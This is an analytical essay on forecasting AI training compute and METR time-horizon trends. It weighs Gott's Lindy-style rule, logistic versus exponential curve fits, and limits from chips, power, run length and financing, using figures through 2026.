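For records that start in 2020 or 2010, measuring in years gives almost the same answer as measuring in orders of magnitude. The formula depends only on the ratio of future to past, and at a constant growth rate, years and orders of magnitude are proportional, so the rate cancels out. The seven orders of magnitude since GPT-1 give a more hopeful result than seven years do because they include the burst of growth that ended in 2020.

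Nagy and colleagues found something similar for costs. Moore's law in its general form predicts cost from the date, while Wright's law predicts it from the total number of units produced so far. The two forecast almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially, so the date and total production can stand in for each other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the great majority of cases the two laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Forecasting from total production instead of the date therefore gives little protection against a break in the trend.

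### Is the present a random moment?

Gott's derivation fails if the observer's timing depends on the stage the trend has reached. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, gives the example of wedding guests, who should not use the formula to predict how long the marriage will last, because the couple invited them to see its beginning.

People who discuss AI trends have the opposite problem. A growth trend attracts attention and investment only after it has gone on long enough to impress people, and hardly anyone hears about the ones that ended in their second year. People began to argue from the growth in AI training compute because seven orders of magnitude is an impressive number. Suppose that nobody would have noticed the trend in its first five years. An observer who meets it in year seven has then arrived at a random moment in the period after year five, so only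 two of the seven years count in the formula. The chance of five more years falls from 58 per cent to 2/7, or 29 per cent. The five-year threshold is invented, but any such threshold would lower the estimate.

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but denies that we can infer anything from this about a thing whose age we know. Before we learn its age, our idea of how long such things last gives it some chance, *Q*(*T*), of lasting at least *T* years in total. Learning that it has reached age *t* rules out every shorter life and changes nothing else, so the chance of at least *s* more years is *Q*(*t* + *s*)/*Q*(*t*).

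This equals Gott's formula only if *Q* is proportional to 1/*T*. The yearly risk of ending in the near future is then always one divided by the age in years, or about one in seven for a seven-year-old trend and one in sixteen for a sixteen-year-old one. This pattern makes sense only if we can identify no natural time scale for the process. When there is an obvious one, Gott's formula gives absurd results, such as a one-in-three chance that a woman turning fifty will live past 150.

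In 1999 Caves also listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues, picked the six over ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. He gave Gott odds of two to one, which made each bet very favourable to Gott by Gott's own formula. Gott declined. Caves's second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), reported that all six dogs had died and that Caves would have won every bet.

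Gott replies that the oldest dogs are a special group, and that the formula should work for a dog chosen at random. He adds that it has done well in tests on whole populations. For 313 national leaders in office on the day his 1993 paper appeared, its 95 per cent range was right in 295 cases and wrong in 17, with one still undecided. But the range runs from one thirty-ninth of the present age to 39 times the present age, and Caves points out that almost anyone could succeed with limits that wide. The formula's more informative claims, which are about long survival, failed for the dogs. The same problem arises for AI trends, because someone who asks whether this one will last ten more years is asking about a single trend of known age, which is the case in dispute.

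One of Gott's examples shows how much relevant knowledge can narrow a forecast. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Gott narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days by using the constitution and the history of earlier presidents. Clinton served 2,795 more days.

The compute trend also has natural time scales. If the largest training run grows 5× a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5×, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. At that rate, a run that used 1 per cent of the world's AI chips would need all of them in less than seven years, however long the trend had already lasted.

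### Who has to explain themselves

Alexander presents Lindy's law as a default for people who have no model. His essay criticizes the saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that flatten out. He accepts that this is true but objects that it gives no date for the flattening. He therefore argues that anyone who claims AI capabilities will never reach some alarming level should either model what drives the trend, such as data centre growth and algorithmic progress, or explain why their default is not Lindy's law.

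Caves and Alexander disagree less than they seem to. Caves calls Gott's rule the best bet for anyone who can identify no time scales, and Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the best forecasts come from understanding the process. The remaining dispute is over how much anyone understands about AI. The supply of chips and money is partly predictable. It is much harder to predict how long researchers will keep finding ways around each new obstacle, so Gott's rule is more defensible for that question.

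The default is a good reply to someone who insists, without a model, that progress is about to stall, because it gives the trend a better than three in four chance of lasting another two years. But by Alexander's own figures, a seven-year-old trend has a 41 per cent chance of lasting ten more years, so a forecaster who expects it to last that long needs a model as much as the sceptic does. Alexander also reports that forecasters who do model AI progress think the current rate of scaling can continue for "another few years", which is well short of ten.

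### Putting the spread and the break together

The random walk describes the uncertainty while the trend lasts, and Lindy's law gives the probability that it ends. A forecast that uses both also needs a growth rate for the years after the trend ends. Under Gott's formula, a trend of age *t* continues for an average of *t* × ln((*t* + τ)/*t*) of the next τ years. For a seven-year-old trend, that is 3.8 of the next five years and 6.2 of the next ten.

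The table shows average growth in orders of magnitude, with the standard error in brackets. It uses ten yearly changes, a volatility of 0.3 throughout and independent shocks. The version with correlated shocks would count some breaks twice, because Farmer and Lafond fitted it to errors that already included those breaks.

| What happens when the trend ends | Growth over five years | Growth over ten years |
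| --- | --- | --- |
| The trend does not end | 3.5 (0.8) | 7.0 (1.3) |
| Growth slows to 2.5× a year | 3.1 (1.0) | 5.9 (1.8) |
| Growth stops | 2.6 (1.5) | 4.3 (3.0) |

Allowing for a break in the trend changes the ten-year forecast much more than the five-year one. If growth might stop, the average forecast falls by less than one order of magnitude at five years and by 2.7 orders at ten, where the standard error more than doubles. A break could also speed growth up, which would raise the averages. In the median case, a seven-year-old trend lasts another seven years. A five-year forecast can then use the current growth rate throughout, but a ten-year forecast needs a different rate for its last three years, and the record contains no information about that rate.

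## Can the data show when the growth will flatten?

No exponential trend can continue forever. If growth slows gradually, the latest data points should fall a little below the old trend. A forecaster might therefore hope to estimate where growth will level off by fitting a curve that bends, instead of guessing from the trend's age.

### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic:

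*y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the inflection point. The yearly increase in *y* grows until the inflection, when *y* is half of *L*, and shrinks afterwards.

The proportional growth rate is *r*(1 − *y*/*L*), so it depends on how close the quantity *y* is to its ceiling *L*. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the rate is only 1 per cent lower than at the start, and the curve is 1 per cent below the exponential it began on. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, both figures are 10 per cent.

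Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially double every period, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 100,000.

| Periods | Pure exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 992 | 56,723 |

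After six periods the two quantities differ by only 6 per cent, even though their ceilings are a hundredfold apart. Measurements of AI are rarely precise enough to detect that difference. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting its analysis. That correction is larger than the gap between the two curves after seven periods. The forecaster also has to estimate the early growth rate from the same points, and a slightly slower exponential can fit part of the bend. By the eighth period the gap is 20 per cent and may be visible, but the lower curve is then only two periods from its inflection, which would give about eight months' warning with time horizons doubling about every four months.

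Compute estimates are too rough to show whether growth has begun to flatten. Bhatia's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about half what growth of 4× a year would have produced. On a logistic curve, that gap would put training compute at its inflection point now, with a ceiling of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But the gap is well within the error of such estimates.

### The peak that epidemiologists could not date

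Epidemiologists faced a similar problem in 2020, though they had daily data and understood the process behind the curve much better. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March. The model matched the past well, but its 95 per cent range for the future included both an epidemic that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. It gave the lockdown only a 26 per cent chance of producing a peak. Spain closed all non-essential businesses the next day, and active cases peaked around 18 April.

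Castro and colleagues generated error-free case numbers from their own equations and fitted the model to the growth phase. The possible futures still spread out rapidly, and adding more days of data did not always narrow them, so bad data were not the main problem.

In their model, a strong enough lockdown ends the growth, while a weaker one only slows it to a lower exponential rate. The case curve bends either way. A logistic curve cannot represent the second outcome, so anyone who fits one will mistake every slowdown for an approaching ceiling. Growth in the training compute of the largest language models slowed around 2020 without reaching a ceiling, and then continued at a fairly steady lower rate.

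The comparison with AI is imperfect because forecasting was hardest near the threshold between controlling the epidemic and only slowing it, and nobody has shown that AI progress has such a threshold. But Spain's peak probably also depended partly on a decision made after the last data point, and future training compute likewise depends on spending decisions that companies have not yet made.

### An inflection in June 2025

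Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that AI progress had already passed its inflection point. Their paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, later became a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons, and the curve placed the inflection in June 2025.

Such an early inflection implies a low ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. A curve with this inflection that passed near GPT-5's result would level off at only a few hours.

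The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. By that measure, missing a five-hour horizon by 10 per cent counts 36 times as much as missing a five-minute horizon completely. The last few models therefore largely determine the curve, despite the long record of exponential growth before them.

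Their second model gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It divides AI capability into base ability, which comes from training on large amounts of text, and reasoning ability, which developers add through later training. Overall capability is the product of the two, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Each ability improves at its own rate and eventually levels off, so overall growth slows when base ability nears its ceiling and again when reasoning ability does. The model projects a plateau in the near future.

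Because the model has only two factors, it rules out a third source of improvement by assumption. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that capability could have more components, and that they lack enough information about leading models to separate them. They also acknowledge that their assumption that the components multiply needs testing. Finally, they concede that they judged their curves on the same data they used to fit them, and that these curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's trend.

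They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own. They also propose judging the rival curves by how well each predicts later models. The next table gives 50 per cent time horizons from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Metavert and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

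| Model | When METR published its result | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

Within weeks of the paper appearing, Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon roughly twice that of the best earlier model. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found an advance roughly in line with the trend, though the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability. Faisal reports that by November the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

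Progress at Anthropic may even have sped up after the supposed inflection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&amp;D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

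The later results refute an inflection in June 2025 and a ceiling of a few hours. They also support the paper's more modest point, since two curves fitted to the same horizons gave such different forecasts. They do not rule out a higher ceiling, because a logistic curve that levels off at, say, year-long tasks would have predicted nearly the same scores.

METR's stated reasons for preferring an exponential have the same limitation. It calls the logistic a poor fit because it has seen no evidence of slowing, and adds that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The second reason is correct, but it undercuts the first, because if we can't estimate the ceiling from the data, we also can't use the data to favour an exponential over a logistic with a ceiling far above current levels.

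### Four curves through the same points

Moss (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time people need for it and on a random amount, because tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard.

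Moss fitted four curves for how ability changes over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic and a power law produced faster-than-exponential growth, and an S-curve levelled off. All four were almost equally good at predicting results left out of the fit and at matching observed success rates. The table shows when each curve would reach two levels of the time horizon at 50 per cent success, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets. Moss associates the higher level, 125 years, with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

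| Curve for ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

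Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about whether or when that would happen.

A METR researcher objected that results from earlier models, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, would count against some of these curves. Moss added those results and found that the fits still differed little. The longer series does have a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well, but a forecaster watching for a bend in 2024 would have seen progress speed up rather than flatten.

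Moss also claims that METR's time horizons at 80 per cent success are about ten times too long. METR staff dispute this, and a statistician who works with METR estimated 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. In Moss's model, a tenfold reduction delays the projected dates by only ten to twenty months. The choice of curve matters far more, because it determines whether AI ever reaches the higher threshold.

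The average growth rate is better supported. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias the analysis did not test for. This would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time.

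Even a real bend in the chart might come from the tasks instead of the models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but warn that difficulty could also rise slowly or steeply across some ranges of longer tasks. Where it rises steeply, the time horizon would flatten even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

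If growth flattened soon, the change would also appear where the measurements are weakest. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). It later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but acknowledged that measurement is becoming more difficult.

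Growth could also slow in some kinds of work while continuing on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success with the corresponding figures from AI use inside two companies, about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is too short to establish a plateau, but the comparison shows that an unbroken trend on one set of tasks does not rule out slower progress on another.

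### False alarms and real plateaus

The failed call of an inflection in June 2025 has well-known precedents. Astral Codex Ten ranks it first in a mock hall of fame of misidentified sigmoids. Solar power forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report, rank second. They repeatedly showed installations leveling off, but installations kept growing. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates rank third. They repeatedly showed the decline easing, which may finally have happened in South Korea last year, but birth rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

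Other trends did stop. The air-speed record rose through several generations of technology, from propellers to jets, with a new generation taking over as the previous one neared its limit. The record then stalled at about 3,500 km/h, when there was too little economic or political reason to pay for the next generation. A logistic curve fitted to propeller aircraft would have predicted a plateau too soon. But once jets neared their limit, anyone who expected another generation to replace them would have been wrong for decades.

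Processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose from about 5 megahertz in the late 1970s to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. They have not doubled in the two decades since, because running chips faster produced more heat than manufacturers could cheaply remove. Manufacturers still increased the total computing power of each chip by putting several processors on it. The overall trend in AI might likewise continue after one input flattens, if developers find a substitute.

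Neither set of examples is a fair sample. One contains only mistaken predictions of a plateau, and the other contains trends, such as air speed and clock speeds, that were picked because growth stopped. Counting errors year by year is also misleading. If a trend lasts 20 years, a forecaster who predicts its end every year will be wrong 19 times and right once, while one who always predicts another year of growth will be right 19 times and wrong once. The second forecaster has a better score but no more insight into when the trend will end, and their one mistake may have serious consequences.

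In a fair test, researchers would choose the trends before anyone knew how they turned out, then score predictions of continued growth and of flattening by the same rule. Farmer and Lafond came closest when they tested forecasts of technology costs against past data, but their sample over-represented trends that lasted because they had left out technologies without clear improvement.

### How far ahead a good fit can see

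A good exponential fit is evidence against a very close ceiling, because growth would already have slowed. How close a ceiling the fit counts against depends on the smallest slowdown the data could reveal. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent range from 3.7 to 5.1, so a 20 per cent fall in the growth rate could easily go unnoticed. On a logistic curve, the growth rate has fallen by 20 per cent when compute reaches a fifth of its ceiling. Seeing no slowdown therefore suggests that the ceiling is at least five times the current level. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, compute grows fivefold in a little over eight months.

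Five more years at that pace would multiply the time horizon by roughly 100,000, from one working week to about 2,000 working years. A ceiling almost anywhere in that range would end the exponential within five years, yet it would be indistinguishable in today's data from a much higher one. The quality of the fit therefore gives a forecaster evidence for the next several months, but very little for the fifth year and none for the tenth.

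Sceptics cannot get a date from the curve either. Growth must end eventually, but that is equally true of a trend with one year left and a trend with thirty. To argue that growth will flatten soon, they have to say what will cause it and when. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted for example that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning came to take up a sizable share of spending on compute and could no longer expand so quickly. The doubling time reported in November shows no such slowdown yet, but the predicted period has another year left. For training compute itself, the possible causes are easier to measure, because every larger run needs more chips, electricity and money.

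## What would have to be supplied for compute to keep growing?

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the operations each dollar buys. If spending grows 3.5× a year and operations per dollar grow 1.5×, compute grows a little over 5×. Compute also equals the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Either breakdown lets a forecaster check a projected growth rate against budgets, chip production and electricity supply.

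### Where past growth came from

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts growth in the cost of leading training runs at about 2.5× a year. The cost of the hardware in leading clusters, the groups of linked chips that developers train on, grew by only 1.9× a year. Longer runs explain most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020, and 1.9 times 1.4 is about 2.7.

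Chip performance per dollar has risen more slowly than spending, by about 1.3× a year. Combined with spending growth of 2.5× a year, that gives compute growth of about 3.3× a year, less than the historical 4–5×. The estimates cover different sets of models, and the move to lower-precision arithmetic probably explains some of the gap. Spending growth of 3.5× and efficiency growth of 1.5× are therefore round numbers for a fast case, not measured rates.

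Since 2018, most of the growth has come from using more chips at once. Longer training runs contributed less, and faster chips contributed least. Of the three, only faster chips make a given amount of compute cheaper, so most of the growth required more spending.

### The bill after five years and after ten

Developers rarely disclose what a training run costs, but its compute allows a rough estimate. An Nvidia H100, the chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that speed and each chip costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million and 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, while Bhatia estimates that GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷.

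| Cost of a run today | Growth in spending per year | After five years | After ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 3.5× | $525 billion | $276 trillion |
| $100 million | 3.5× | $53 billion | $28 trillion |
| $1 billion | 2.5× | $98 billion | $9.5 trillion |
| $100 million | 2.5× | $10 billion | $950 billion |

The world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a run costing $276 trillion is impossible. Even $28 trillion would be about a quarter of world output. Starting from a run a tenth as expensive makes little difference, because spending that grows 3.5× a year makes up a factor of ten in less than two years.

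The five-year figures are extreme but not absurd. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $47 billion in May 2026 and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. A $525 billion run would cost over seven times their combined annualized revenue, while a $53 billion run would cost less than that total.

The bottom row of the table is the only ten-year projection that looks affordable, with a cost of roughly what the whole industry now invests in a year. But it assumes slower growth in spending. With efficiency growing 1.5× a year, compute would grow 3.75× a year, not 5×. The projection also starts from a model with a tenth of Astra's compute.

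These are the costs of using a cluster for one run. Building the cluster costs far more, but it can serve several runs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it can reach $50 billion, according to The Information.

### Two forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study of the physical limits, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimated the largest training run that each input could support by the end of the decade. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible.

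| Input | Largest run it could support by 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power, with training spread across US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³¹ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the tightest constraint and latency the loosest. Latency matters because data must pass through a model's layers in order, and chips must exchange results between steps. Adding chips can shorten this process only up to a point, so a very large model might take too long to train.

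The 2025 report shifted from what was feasible to what was likely. It forecasts that the compute trend will continue, leading to a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 on a cluster costing about $200 billion and using about 10 gigawatts. Few power plants generate that much, but developers have begun to train single models across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini Ultra. No single site therefore has to supply all the electricity. Developers can also add power quickly with off-grid gas generators or with solar panels and batteries. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the report, concludes that power is unlikely to limit growth before 2028 and that later shortages look solvable.

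The 2025 cost estimate now looks low. At $38 billion a gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $380 billion, nearly twice that estimate, though the estimate may leave out some of the cost of buildings and power equipment.

The spread of reasoning models had also made the authors less worried about data. Training sets for language models have grown 2.7× a year, while people have produced only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens of usable public text. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens growing at that rate would reach nearly 6 × 10¹⁵ after five years, several times the upper estimate. Images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold, if training on them improves models enough to be worth the cost. Models can also generate their own training data. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's R1, which turned tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems into trillions of tokens for reinforcement learning.

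Developers can reuse text too. Vladimir Nesov points to experiments from 2023 in which training on the same data about five times worked nearly as well as having five times as much data. Those datasets had fewer than a trillion tokens, so the result may not carry over to today's datasets. A shortage of text is unlikely to stop compute growing by 2030, since synthetic data takes plenty of compute to generate and use. It is less certain that this compute would improve models as much as training on new human text did.

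Data and power appear manageable, so the main uncertainty, according to the report, is investment. Developers will pay for larger training runs only if they expect the resulting models to earn enough to justify the cost.

Growth slower than 5× a year would be enough to meet both forecasts. If the largest run in September 2026 used 10²⁷ FLOP, compute would have to grow about 3.4× a year to reach 10²⁹ by the middle of 2030, or 4.1× a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹. Both studies stop at 2030, one year short of the end of a five-year forecast made at the end of 2026 and six years short of the end of a ten-year one.

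### Chips are arriving more slowly

The 2.5× yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold chips is down from about 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT appeared (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find that change statistically significant and thinks buyers may be between chip generations. Nvidia's reported sales did not yet include its new Rubin chips.

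The stock of chips can grow faster than sales for a while, but the two rates converge if sales growth is steady. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. In the most recent year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers, it grew 2.6×.

Training runs are growing 5× a year and the supply of chips 2.5×, so a run's share of the world's chips doubles each year. How long that can continue depends on the share a run takes today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁸ operations in three months. A three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore take about 1.6 per cent of the world's capacity, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP less than 0.2 per cent. The 2025 report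 estimated a frontier run's share at 2.5 per cent.

The next table shows how many years of doubling it would take for a run of constant length to reach various shares.

| Share today | Years to 10% | Years to 25% | Years to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 5.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 2.5% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

A single training run would meet practical limits well before it needed every chip in the world. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute, and it needed those chips for research and serving customers as well as training. If the training compute for Astra's successors grew 5× a year for five years, one run would need about half of the world's chips. After ten years, it would need 16 times as many as existed.

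The leading companies can still increase their share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. In its illustration, two companies with a combined share of 20 per cent quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share reaches 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. If the stock instead grows 2.6× a year, as in the latest data, their share reaches 80 per cent in a little over three years.

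After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining growth of 4× a year would then require investment in AI to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even without that speedup, compute would continue to grow for years, because companies would keep adding to the chips they already had.

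Serving customers also competes with training for chips. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the price of renting a chip for an hour has risen by about 30 per cent this year. The 2025 report still expects training to keep pace. It argues that a company wastes money if it puts nearly all its compute into serving customers, because a better-trained model needs less computation to answer a question equally well. But Anthropic's figures suggest that large final training runs can be a low priority. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 1.5 per cent of that at $2 per chip-hour.

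### The limit on longer runs

Developers can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but there is an economic limit to this. A company that starts training later can use better algorithms and hardware, so a run that lasts too long will be outcompeted by one that began after it.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date, and technology improves at a continuous rate *g*. If it fixes its methods and hardware when a run begins, a run of length *L* produces a result proportional to:

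*L* × e^(−*gL*)

The first factor is the gain from training longer, and the second is the loss from starting earlier. Their product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35×, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster progress would shorten it. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the best length would be under six months.

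If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. But the 2025 report cites signs that runs had already stopped getting longer, at about two months. If so, lengthening them could still provide a one-time gain of roughly a factor of four.

A gain of that size cannot sustain a yearly growth rate for long. If training runs stop getting longer, growth falls from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but they would then take a larger share of the world's supply and reach its limit sooner.

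### Who is paying

Between 2023 and early 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70 per cent a year, while the cash generated by their operations grew about 23 per cent a year. Epoch AI projected that spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft was not projected to reach it until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 30 per cent in a year, but its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

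The five companies remain profitable and can borrow or sell shares. By June they had raised $255 billion in 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Analysts have so far raised their forecasts of the companies' 2026 spending, from a consensus of about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

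Outside investors are also willing to lend to AI developers themselves. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with it. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites.

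Anthropic's suppliers carry much of the risk. Broadcom, which makes the chips for Google, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google supports the rent on the data centres. Lenders charged 8.5 per cent interest on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom did not guarantee, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The deals are good evidence that finance will be available for the next few years, since Broadcom and the lenders hope to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028. Under these deals, however, a fall in demand for AI would hurt suppliers and lenders together, which could end the lending abruptly.

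Revenue growth is the best reason to expect spending to continue. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and the 2025 report found that AI companies' revenues had been tripling every year. If the combined $72 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI tripled annually for five more years, it would reach about $17 trillion, or about a sixth of today's world output. A $525 billion training run would take only 3 per cent of that revenue. But another five years of tripling would bring revenue to roughly forty times today's world output, so neither revenue nor spending can follow its present trend for a decade.

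The same is true of overall spending on chips, although it grows more slowly. At 70 per cent a year, $730 billion becomes about $10 trillion after five years and $147 trillion after ten. The 2.5× growth in supply looks like the cautious assumption for a ten-year forecast, but it depends on that increase in spending. Once spending levels off, only faster improvement in chips could keep supply growing at the same rate.

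AI infrastructure can take years to finance and build, according to The Information, so current projects partly show how much compute will be available in the near future. Chips began arriving for Anthropic's programme within a year of the announcement, but lenders expect to have paid out only about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by summer 2027. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its sites at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power supply would grow 2.5× a year, down from 3×, but it would still have enough for the 10-gigawatt run that the 2025 report expected in 2030. Forecasters can check such plans for the next two or three years, but there are few orders for 2031 and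 none for 2036.

### A slowdown after 2028

Nesov argues that growth in training compute will slow once spending can no longer keep rising. Nesov estimates that training compute has been growing about 3.55× a year, mostly because budgets have grown, and expects the largest training systems of 2028 to cost about $140 billion each. Such a system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If budgets then stopped growing, compute would increase only as fast as price-performance, at about 1.4× a year. Growth of 2,000× took six years at the old rate and would take more than 22 at the new one.

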